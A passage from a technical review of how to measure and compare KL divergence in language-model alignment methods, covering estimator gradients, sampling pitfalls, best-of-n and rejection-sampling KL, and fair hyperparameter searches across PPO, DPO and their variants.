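The extra arithmetic is small compared with the computation needed to run the models, which produce the full distributions anyway, so the main constraint is memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives typical vocabulary sizes as 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a 300-token answer involves 45 million probabilities per model, or about 180 megabytes at four bytes each. A measurement script can process one answer at a time and keep only the total, but training needs the probabilities for a whole batch at once.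 For training, Zhang and Ba compute the exact sum over only the most likely tokens (32 in most of their runs) and add one randomly drawn token to represent the rest, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

### The value and the gradient are separate problems

Evaluating a finished model requires only the value of its KL divergence. During training, PPO and similar methods also need the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights increases the KL divergence fastest. An estimator can give the right value but the wrong gradient. This is because the trained model determines which answers are sampled and also appears in the log ratio, but automatic differentiation, which training software uses to compute gradients, accounts only for the log ratio.

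The penalty's effect depends on whether the developer puts it in the reward or the loss. In the reward, the penalty is a fixed number subtracted for each sampled answer, and the algorithm makes answers with large penalties less likely. In the loss, the software differentiates the estimator. For $k_1$, that derivative is the derivative of $\log\pi(y)$, which averages exactly zero over sampled answers. This is because probabilities sum to one, so any increase for some answers is matched by an equal decrease for others. The penalty therefore has no effect on the average gradient, whatever the size of $\beta$.

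In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the gradients for $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both places. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Penalty | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | correct for the KL of whole answers | stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | zero | unstable in several runs |
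| $k_3$ in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | that of KL in the other direction, token by token | stable |

GRPO popularized putting $k_3$ in the loss, while early work on learning from human feedback put $k_1$ in the reward. Both are stable, but they restrain the model differently. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, the Qwen model trained with $k_1$ in the reward scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology than the one trained with $k_3$ in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. During training, the $k_3$ runs had lower KL divergence when averaged over the reference model's outputs, and the $k_1$ runs produced less varied text. Shah and colleagues compared the runs at equal $\beta$, not equal KL, so some of the difference in scores may reflect how far each run moved from the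 reference model.

A second set of experiments sampled answers from an outdated copy of the model, as large training runs often do. None of the four configurations has an unbiased gradient in this setting, but the same two remained stable and prevented instabilities that appeared without any penalty.

Zhang and Ba reach a different recommendation. The gradient for whole answers penalizes each token for the divergence of every token after it, and they argue that in long reasoning tasks a token should be penalized only for its own divergence. By that standard, $k_2$ gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, even though its value is biased. The values of $k_1$ and $k_3$ are correct, but their gradients are wrong. Zhang and Ba cite results on seven question-answering datasets, where WARP, an algorithm with a whole-answer penalty, averaged 10.6% and GRPO averaged 31.2%. WARP differs from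 GRPO in more than its penalty, so these results don't show how much of the gap the penalty caused. *A Comedy of Estimators* isolates the effect of the penalty better, but its tasks allowed mostly short answers.

A less noisy gradient estimate can also move the frontier. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a plain gradient estimate and 18 with a Rao–Blackwellized one, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.01 to 0.1. The Rao–Blackwellized runs produced 76% of the points on the joint frontier of reward against KL, and 95% of those below 5 nats. DPO avoids this problem because its loss contains no sampled KL estimate. So a default setting in a PPO library can shift PPO's frontier without affecting DPO's, and readers can't tell whether this happened if a paper reports only $\beta$.

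The KL values logged during training are a poor substitute for measurement. Amini and colleagues show that the usual formula in open-source PPO code, which reuses answers from a slightly older copy of the model, has an expected value equal to the KL divergence from the reference model minus the KL divergence from that older copy. Some methods also penalize distance from a model that changes during training. Zhang and Ba use a running average of the model's recent weights, so the model can drift far from the reference model while the penalized distance stays small.

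### How many answers are enough

Suppose the log ratios of sampled answers have a standard deviation of 12 nats. The standard error of an average over 256 answers is then 12/√256 = 0.75 nats, and the 95% interval is about ±1.5 nats. That is precise enough to distinguish a model at 5 nats from one at 10, but not from one at 6. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 nats would take about 2,200 answers.

Tang and colleagues estimated each KL divergence from 256 prompts with one answer per prompt, and each win rate from 2,048 prompts. If their log ratios varied as much as in the example, every point on their graphs could be off by 1.5 nats horizontally. Using all 2,048 prompts for the KL estimates too would have cut that error to about 0.5 nats. The log ratios probably varied less for many of their checkpoints. For normally distributed log ratios, the variance is twice the KL divergence, so a model at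 10 nats would have a standard deviation of 4.5 on a single prompt and an interval of ±0.55 over 256 prompts. The film-review results fit this rule well. Their standard deviation of 0.16 for an average over 512 prompts corresponds to 3.6 for one answer, and the rule gives 3.7 at 6.76 nats.

A spread of 12 would therefore mean either that the model is very far from the reference model, at 72 nats, or that it is closer but its KL divergence varies a lot between prompts. The second is quite possible, since training can move a model much further on some prompts than on others.

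The best way to narrow the interval depends on which source of variance dominates. Suppose 108 of the total variance of 144 comes from differences between prompts and 36 from sampling. Sampling four answers to each of 256 prompts gives an interval of ±1.3 nats, while sampling one answer to each of 1,024 prompts gives ±0.7. Rao–Blackwellization reduces only the sampling variance. If it halved the 36, the interval for 256 prompts with one answer each would shrink only from ±1.5 to ±1.4.

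When all methods answer the same fixed prompts and the claim concerns only those prompts, the uncertainty in the KL estimate comes only from sampling the answers, not from differences between prompts. In the example, this narrows the interval for 256 answers to ±0.7. Whichever interval applies belongs on the graph as a horizontal error bar, because an error in KL shifts the point at which the researcher reads off the failure rate.

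### Errors that a larger sample does not fix

The most common error is probably a mismatch in sampling settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before a token is drawn, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, the 90% model from the two-answer example gives A 98.8% of the time, and its KL divergence is 0.63 nats, compared with 0.37 at temperature 1. A researcher who samples at 0.5 but scores the answers with the unmodified probabilities gets 0.56 nats, which is not the model's KL divergence at either temperature.

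Comparing $k_1$ with the Rao–Blackwellized value on the same answers reveals the mistake. Both should have the same average if the tokens were sampled from the distribution used to score them. Here, treating each answer as a single token, the averages would be 0.56 and 0.37, and more sampling would not remove the difference.

Truncated sampling distorts the estimate in a similar way. Nucleus sampling, for instance, discards the least likely tokens at each step, so the sample never contains the rare answers that contribute the largest negative log ratios. Truncating the reference model as well can make the KL divergence infinite, because the trained model may pick a token that the truncated reference model cannot produce. The cleanest choice is to measure at temperature 1 without truncation and to generate the answers for the safety tests in the same way. If users will see the model at another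 sampling setting, the failure rate at that setting should be paired with a KL value measured at the same setting.

The probability of an answer includes the probability of stopping where it does, but some scripts strip the end-of-text token before scoring. If the trained model stops at that point with probability 0.2 and the reference model with probability 0.02, stripping the token removes log 10, or 2.3 nats, from that answer's log-ratio. One sign of this error is that the trained model's answers have become much shorter or longer while its measured KL has hardly changed. A length limit causes a related error, because an answer adds nothing more to the total after it is cut off. The share of answers that reach the limit indicates how serious this second error is.

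Another error comes from mixing software. Developers usually generate text with a fast program and train with a different one. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers or order their calculations differently. Even on one system, Tang and colleagues could reproduce a training run from its saved data only up to numerical noise from the hardware. Random discrepancies average out, but if the trained model's log-probabilities come from the first program and the reference model's from the second, a consistent difference of 0.002 nats per token adds 1 nat to a 500-token answer. Scoring both models in the same program at the same numerical precision removes most of the problem. To test for it, the researcher can run the whole procedure with the reference model in place of the trained one. The result should be zero, so any other value is the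 size of the error.

The choice of prompts can bias the comparison between methods. Tang and colleagues drew their 256 prompts from the training set, which suited their purpose because they did not study generalization. But KL divergence may be higher on training prompts than on new ones, because training acts directly on them. This excess may be larger for a DPO run that passes over the same pairs many times than for a PPO run that uses each prompt once. If so, two models with equal KL on training prompts would have different KL on test prompts. Measuring KL on both sets shows how large the gap is for each model.

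Finally, Tang and colleagues print the formula with the reference model's probability in the numerator, which gives the negative of the KL divergence. This is presumably a misprint, since their plotted values are positive, but the same mistake in code would produce an average clearly below zero over hundreds of answers.

### A measuring procedure

1. Set aside at least 1,000 prompts that resemble the training prompts but were not among them, and use the same ones for every checkpoint of every method.
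2. Run the procedure with the reference model in both roles, and fix the software until the result is zero.
3. Sample one answer per prompt from the checkpoint at temperature 1, without truncation, and with a length limit that few answers reach.
4. Run both models over the finished answers in one program. For each answer, save the log ratio of the sampled tokens, including the end-of-text token, and the sum of the exact divergences at each position.
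5. Average both quantities. If they differ by more than their sampling error, look for a mismatch in sampling settings. If they agree, report the one with the smaller standard error.
6. Calculate the 95% interval from the spread across prompts, and add prompts until it is clearly narrower than the differences in KL that the comparison has to resolve.
7. Publish the KL per answer with its interval, the mean answer length, the number of prompts, the sampling settings, and, for any method with a KL penalty, the estimator and whether it was in the reward or the loss.

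## Placing best-of-n and rejection sampling on the KL axis

Best-of-n doesn't train a network whose probabilities researchers could compare with the reference model's, so they usually calculate its KL divergence from $n$ alone. Rejection sampling does train a network, and that network's KL divergence can differ greatly from that of the best-of-n procedure it imitates.

### The formula for best-of-n

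An answer's rank $u$ is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. If no two answers tie and each answer is very unlikely, the ranks of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a density of 1.

Best-of-n returns an answer ranked below $u$ only if all $n$ answers rank below $u$, which happens with probability $u^n$. The density of the returned rank is the derivative, $nu^{n-1}$. Because the reference density is 1, this is also how many times likelier best-of-n makes an answer of that rank. With $n=16$, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, and an answer of middling rank becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm over the returned answers gives the KL divergence:

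$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals $-1/n$.

The table also gives the win rate against one fresh answer from the reference model. It equals $n/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to score highest.

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate under the selecting reward model |
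|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

Beyond the first few rows, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many answers. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion answers per prompt, so best-of-n overlaps with most trained models only at the lower end of the KL axis.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, since only their order matters. It gives the KL divergence from whichever distribution produced the $n$ answers. If those answers come from the reference model at temperature 0.7, the divergence is measured from that distribution, which is the wrong baseline for a comparison with a PPO model measured at temperature 1.

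### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Many papers treat the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is an upper bound. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a reference answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If different answers never tie, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

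$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n,$$

and for every prompt and every $n$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The two sides differ when some answers are likely. An answer with probability 0.3 occupies an interval of ranks 0.3 wide. The formula counts a shift towards the top of that interval as divergence, even though every rank in it stands for the same text. Merging those ranks into one outcome can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

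Beirami and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that has two equally likely answers, one of which the reward model prefers. Best-of-n returns the other answer only if all $n$ draws produce it, so the true KL is $\log 2-h(2^{-n})$, where $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. At $n=4$ the true KL is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At $n=16$ the true KL is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.84. The true KL cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.693, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$.

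The same thing happens whenever there is a single best answer, with probability $\varepsilon_\infty$ under the reference model. With enough draws, best-of-n almost always returns that answer, and its KL levels off at $\log(1/\varepsilon_\infty)$. The formula then exceeds the true KL by about $\log(n\varepsilon_\infty)-1$, which grows without bound as $n$ increases. However, Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the chance that two reference answers to the prompt are identical. If that chance is one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats at $n=16$. For long, free-form answers, the chance is usually well below that.

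For the remaining prompts they propose an estimator that uses the probability $\varepsilon$ of the returned answer under the reference model:

$$d_n(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is the exact KL for a model whose top answer has probability $\varepsilon$ and whose other answers are all very unlikely. The first term covers the draws in which the top answer never appears, and the second covers the draws in which it appears at least once. To use the estimator, a researcher runs best-of-n, sets $\varepsilon$ to the returned answer's probability under the reference model, and averages $d_n(\varepsilon)$ over prompts.

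Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average never falls below the true KL. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical examples, but they have not proved it. The estimate is fairly precise because it always lies between zero and the formula's value. At $n=16$, its standard deviation is at most 0.92 nats, so the standard error over 256 prompts is at most 0.06 nats.

They also ran this test with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on four hand-picked prompts. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was already well above the estimate at about 20 draws. The rewards in these tests were the answer's likelihood and its brevity. Both tend to select answers that were already likely, so an ordinary reward model might produce a smaller gap.

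### Refusals

The gap matters most on safety prompts, because a chat model often answers a harmful request with the same short refusal. Suppose the refusal is always the same text and the reward model scores it above every other response. The table gives the true KL of best-of-16 in this case, for which the formula always gives 1.84 nats.

| Reference model refuses | Best-of-16 refuses | True KL (nats) |
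|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | almost always | 0.11 |
| 50% of the time | almost always | 0.69 |
| 10% of the time | 81% of the time | 1.42 to 1.76 |

In the top row, the refusal's probability rises from 0.9 to almost 1, so the KL divergence is about log(1/0.9), or 0.105. In the bottom row, it is 1.42 if the model has only one other answer and 1.76 if it has very many, because best-of-16 then also selects among the other answers when none of the 16 samples is a refusal. The formula is therefore nearly right when the preferred behaviour is rare, but wrong by a factor of 17 when the reference model already produces that behaviour most of the time.

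Suppose a PPO run from the same reference model also learns to refuse every time, with the same text as best-of-16. Its measured KL on these prompts is 0.11 nats. The two systems behave identically, but a graph that uses the formula value of 1.84 nats for best-of-16 and the measured KL for PPO puts them 1.73 nats apart. A researcher who compares methods at 1.84 nats on this graph would match best-of-16 with a different PPO checkpoint, whose measured KL is 17 times as large.

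This error makes best-of-n look worse on quality. Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves based on the formula are conservative, since the true curve lies further to the left. When a failure becomes more common as KL grows, the error instead makes best-of-n look safer, because the PPO checkpoint it is compared with has a higher true KL. Using a mixed set of prompts reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If half the prompts are harmful requests from the top row and half are open-ended questions, the true average KL for best-of-16 is 0.97 nats.

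Treating refusal as one output is an assumption. If the reference model phrases its refusals in thousands of ways and the reward model scores each one differently, best-of-16 also selects among the phrasings, and the true KL can approach 1.84 nats even when the model refuses 90% of the time. If all refusals score the same and the software returns whichever came first, their relative frequencies don't change and the KL stays at 0.11. Breaking ties by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order makes some phrasings more common, which raises the KL. The estimator can detect a dominant stock refusal because it uses the probability of the actual text, and a researcher can apply it to the safety prompts separately.

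### Best-of-n nearly reaches the highest possible win rate

Even with its KL placed correctly, best-of-n has an advantage in a comparison scored by win rate. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, looked for the distribution with the highest win rate over the reference model at a given KL. Writing $u(y)$ for an answer's rank, the solution is

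$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{c\,u(y)},$$

where a larger constant $c$ gives a larger KL. Its win rate and KL are

$$W=\frac{(c-1)e^c+1}{c\,(e^c-1)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=c\,W-\log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

Best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats and a win rate of 66.7%, while the highest possible win rate at that KL is 67.6%. Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats and a win rate of 94.12%, while the highest possible is 94.13%. Gui and colleagues report that the gap between best-of-n and the highest possible win rate is largest at $n=2$, where it is below one percentage point.

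The result assumes that the reward model that selects the answers also judges the win rate, and that scores are continuous, so that no answer is likely enough to produce ties. Under those assumptions, no PPO or DPO model at 1.84 nats can exceed the win rate of best-of-16 by more than about a hundredth of a point. Best-of-n is therefore almost certain to rank first in such a comparison, and its rank gives almost no evidence about how good its answers are.

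Best-of-n also benefits from having the same KL on every open-ended prompt. A trained model's KL may be 1 nat on half the prompts and 5 nats on the others. Even if it had the highest possible win rate at each KL, it would average 93%, compared with 98% at 3 nats on every prompt.

The advantage is smaller when the score is average reward, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers and not the size of the differences in reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a KL of 0.42 nats and an average reward of 0.24, but the best distribution at that KL has an average reward of 0.32. Best-of-4 moves much of its probability to the middle answer, which ranks above the most likely answer but has a much lower reward than the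 top one.

Two methods with equal KL and similar win rates can also treat the lowest-ranked answers differently. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n solves the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty if the reward is roughly the logarithm of the answer's rank and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. The logarithm falls steeply as the rank approaches zero, where the worst answers are, so best-of-n avoids the worst answers more strongly than it seeks the best ones.

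Another three-answer model, which Beirami and colleagues use to compare the two distributions, shows the size of this effect. From worst to best, its answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-4 has a KL of 0.45 nats, a win rate of 71.7% with ties counted as half, and a 0.8% chance of returning the worst answer. The distribution that maximizes win rate at the same KL wins 72.4% of the time but returns the worst answer in 4.1% of cases. If the reward model ranks harmful answers last, best-of-n can therefore look five times safer at equal KL and nearly the same win rate. That difference would be real, but it would disappear if the reward model ranked harmful answers highly.

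### Why rejection sampling has no formula

Fine-tuning on best-of-16 answers would give the KL of best-of-16 if the model reproduced the selected distribution exactly, which would require unlimited data and a perfect fit. The fine-tuning loss does move the model towards that distribution, since it minimizes the KL divergence averaged over the *selected* answers. But it penalizes the model mainly for missing selected answers, and much less for keeping answers that were not selected. When Sessa and colleagues trained a summarization model towards best-of-8 with this loss alone, its summaries had lower reward ranks than those from versions trained with a loss averaged partly or entirely over the model's own outputs.

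*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes that rejection sampling also trains on a finite pool of answers and can overfit to it. Overfitting can raise the KL far above that of the selection step. Suppose the selected answer to a prompt has a log-probability of −50 under the reference model, which is ordinary for a paragraph of text. If many passes over the data teach the model to give that answer every time, its KL on that prompt is 50 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for the selection step alone. On new prompts the KL may be much lower.

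Selecting by a reward threshold gives a different KL from taking the best of a fixed number of answers. If a share $w$ of the reference model's answers passes, each of those becomes $1/w$ times as likely, and Beirami and colleagues show that the KL is exactly $\log(1/w)$. A threshold that one answer in 16 passes needs an average of 16 draws per accepted answer, the same number as best-of-16, but its KL is 2.77 nats rather than 1.84. At an equal KL of 1.84 nats, a threshold gives a win rate of 92.0%, about two points below best-of-16.

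Using a single threshold for all prompts also spreads KL unevenly. If half the answers to ordinary questions pass but only 1% of the answers to harmful requests do, the selected data's KL from the reference model is 0.69 nats on the questions and 4.6 on the requests. Beirami and colleagues give an unbiased estimate of the KL on each prompt. If draw $M$ is the first to pass, the estimate is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{M-1}$, or zero when $M=1$.

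Repeated rounds increase the KL by more than the per-round values suggest. Taking the best of four answers from a model that already reproduces best-of-4 is equivalent to best-of-16, because the best answer ranks below $u$ only if all four do, and each does with probability $u^4$, which gives $u^{16}$. Sessa and colleagues generalize this, showing that $M$ exact rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-$n^M$. Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore take the KL from 0.64 to 1.84 to 3.17 nats, whereas tripling the first round's KL would give only 1.91. In real training, fitting errors also carry over from each round to the next.

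### What happened when researchers measured it

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) plotted best-of-n and trained models on one graph in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. The task was again to generate positive film reviews with a GPT-2 model, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. For best-of-n, they plotted KL from the formula, which they describe as an upper bound. For the trained models, they measured KL on 512 test prompts. They did 32 rejection-sampling runs, using the best of n answers per prompt for 16 values of n from 10 to 600, with two random seeds for each value.

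Exact copies of best-of-n would have had a KL divergence between 1.40 and 5.40 nats. Amini and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models diverged too far from the reference model compared with the other trained methods, and had a poor trade-off between reward and KL. Using the formula to place these models on the KL axis would have hidden this problem.

Gui and colleagues used the same method to fine-tune a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the best of eight answers for dialogue and summarization, but it did only marginally better than the reference model. An exact copy of best-of-8 would have won 89% of comparisons with the reference at a KL divergence of 1.20 nats. The value of $n$ therefore didn't predict this small gain or the other group's result, in which the models moved too far.

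The film-review experiment also shows how much the choice of score affects a matched-KL ranking. Amini and colleagues pooled the checkpoints of PPO, DPO and two methods that train a model to imitate best-of-n. On the joint frontier of win rate against KL, 42% of the points came from DPO and 4% from PPO. On the frontier of average reward against KL, 33% came from PPO and 10% from DPO. Both scores used the same classifier, but average reward also depends on the margin of each win.

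Rejection sampling results are easier to interpret when the fine-tuned model's measured KL is reported next to the KL of the selected data, which can be calculated from the best-of-n formula or the threshold's acceptance rate. If the selected data has a KL of 1.84 nats and the model's KL is 0.4, training probably stopped too early or fitted the data poorly. If the model's KL is 12, most of it came from fine-tuning itself, and making fewer passes over the data or using more answers per prompt may remove the excess.

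## Giving every method an equal hyperparameter search

The height of a method's KL frontier depends on how well the researcher searched for good settings. The learning rate (the size of each update to the weights), the batch size (how many answers each update uses) and many smaller settings can raise or lower the whole curve. If PPO's frontier lies below DPO's at 5 nats, PPO may be the worse algorithm, or the researcher may have found good settings only for DPO.

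Researchers use the word "fair" for three tuning policies that measure different things:

- Using the same settings for every method measures how the methods perform at one learning rate and one $\beta$, which may suit one loss and not another.
- Giving every method the same number of trials, and letting its best trial represent it, measures what a developer with that budget can expect.
- Tuning each method until further trials stop helping measures the best the method can do.

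To support a claim about the algorithms themselves, such as that DPO makes a model more harmful than PPO does at equal KL, researchers must tune each method until further trials stop helping. This approach also takes the most compute, and published comparisons often use less.

### One learning rate and one β for every loss

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) did about 240 training runs in one codebase, OXRL, so that two runs on fixed data could differ only in their loss function. The runs started from Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of school math problems with numerical answers. In the main comparison, every method used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and DPO and its variants used a $\beta$ of 0.1. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the models answered correctly in the required format.

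| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO (a DPO variant) | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO (a DPO variant) | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO (a DPO variant) | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO comes last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Li attributes the reversal to model size and concludes that rankings from small models don't predict those from larger ones. But the shared $\beta$ complicates this reading, because $\beta$ means something different in SimPO's loss:

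$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a sum over all tokens, while SimPO multiplies it by an average per token. For 100-token answers, a SimPO $\beta$ of 0.1 has the same scale as a DPO $\beta$ of 0.001. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced the method, recommends a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5. At that answer length, this is equivalent to a DPO $\beta$ of 0.02 to 0.025, which is within the range of 0.01 to 0.1 that the paper searched for DPO.

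With a lower $\beta$, training keeps working on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Li set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, a pair reaches the margin only when the average token of the preferred answer is 5 nats likelier than that of the other answer, or about 150 times as likely. With $\beta$ at 2.5, it needs to be only 0.2 nats likelier, or 22%. Once the preferred answer is ahead by 1 nat per token, the loss pushes on that pair with only a fifth of its initial strength at a $\beta$ of 2.5, but with 96% of it at 0.1.

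The $\beta$ used for SimPO in each experiment is uncertain. The appendix to Li's paper lists 0.1, but according to the discussion, a second study, of 20 DPO variants, used each variant's published defaults, which for SimPO would mean 2.0 or more. At the same model size, SimPO scored 38.7% in the main comparison and 38.2% in the second study. The similar scores suggest, but don't prove, that both used the same settings. A poor $\beta$ can't fully explain SimPO's results at that size, because SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters with the same listed value.

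Li also switched to LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, for the 7-billion-parameter runs. The learning rate stayed at $10^{-6}$, although developers usually choose a much higher rate for LoRA. Li tested LoRA separately at 3 billion parameters, where it changed scores by at most 1.6 points, but did not do full fine-tuning at 7 billion. Only a search over $\beta$ and the learning rate at each size could show whether the reversal comes from scale or from the settings.

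The scoring also accounts for part of the reversal. When Li accepted a correct number in any format, DPO led at 7 billion parameters with 85.0%, and SimPO came fourth of the five trained models with 81.0%.

Li's study of 20 variants found none significantly better than plain DPO. Li trained each variant five times at 1.5 billion parameters and used a strict significance threshold, because 19 comparisons would otherwise be likely to produce a false positive. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the test, but the five best variants led by 2.4 to 4.1. Li's claim of 80% power to detect a one-point difference can't be right, because the power at that spread is closer to 1%. The result therefore rules out large improvements at default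 settings, but not gains of a few points, and it doesn't show what tuning would do.

Li also found a bug in OXRL's code. Changing the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, should change the order of the training examples. OXRL never passed the seed to the PyTorch component that orders the data, so that component used its default of zero in every run. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% with each of three different seeds. After Li fixed the bug and retrained, DPO averaged 49.1% and SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The order of the five methods in the table stayed the same.

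At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs with working seeds scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs, so SimPO's two-point lead at that size comes from a single ordering of the data. In the study of variants, 12 of the 20 ended with identical losses for all five seeds, yet the paper reports a spread in accuracy for every variant. Identical scores from different seeds are the clearest sign that the seed is not changing the data order, and a researcher can check this by comparing the first few batches of two runs.

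### PPO before and after tuning

Results comparing DPO with PPO have changed as researchers tuned PPO better. In their film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tried four values of $\beta$ for DPO and four target KLs for PPO, and found that DPO's frontier lay above PPO's. These settings mainly control how far along the KL axis a run goes, so varying them doesn't show whether a different batch size would have raised PPO's whole curve.

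*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) looked for ways to improve PPO by starting with a batch size of 64 and adding three techniques in turn. Advantage normalization measures how much better or worse each answer scores than the value model predicted, then rescales these differences in each batch to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the size of the updates no longer depends on the scale of the reward. A larger batch, 512 answers by default, makes each update less noisy. A moving-average reference model slowly follows the trained model, so the KL penalty restrains the trained model less as training goes on.

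The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue and a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The dialogue score comes from a reward model that was not used in training, and the programming score is the percentage of problems solved within five attempts.

| | Dialogue reward | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
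| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |

Iterative DPO repeats DPO on new answers from the model. On programming problems, a researcher who stopped at basic PPO would have ranked it far below iterative DPO and concluded that reinforcement learning damages the model. With all three techniques, PPO led at every level of difficulty. On dialogue, even basic PPO was ahead, and tuning barely changed its score. An untuned baseline therefore distorts the comparison more on some tasks than on others, and a researcher who tests only an easy task can miss the distortion.

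Xu and colleagues compared scores without matching KL. This matters most for the moving-average reference, which lets the trained model drift further from its starting point. The extra gains in that row could come from a higher score-KL frontier or from moving further along the same one. A matched-KL study can use a moving-average reference, but it has to measure KL from the original reference model.

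DPO received less tuning than PPO. Xu and colleagues fixed DPO's learning rate at $10^{-6}$ and searched only over batch sizes. They separately tested three $\beta$ values, which changed the dialogue reward by at most 0.014. For PPO, they also kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. On CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark, the model solved 15.2% of problems before DPO training and none afterward, and its output included much meaningless code. This collapse may have come from the method, the data or a learning rate unsuited to this task, and a search over learning rates would help distinguish these explanations. The study therefore shows convincingly that poor tuning had held PPO back, but it gives weaker evidence that PPO would still outperform a well-tuned DPO.

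### The same search for every relative of DPO

Meng and colleagues write that earlier work may have underestimated how much tuning matters and therefore reported weak baselines. They searched the same four learning rates for every method, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, because the best rate varied between methods and the choice of rate greatly affected the results. For Llama-3-Base, they chose the sampling temperature by testing only DPO and then used that temperature for all methods, which if anything favoured DPO.

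Meng and colleagues didn't search method-specific settings equally, however. They tried three values of $\beta$ for DPO, but two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO. If they tried every combination with every learning rate, DPO had 12 configurations and SimPO had 48. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline methods also used unequal searches.

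In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) came closer to an equal search. They compared eight methods that learn from fixed preference pairs, started each one from the same fine-tuned model, and searched at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates per method. They also added a $\beta$ to ORPO and ASFT, which originally had none.

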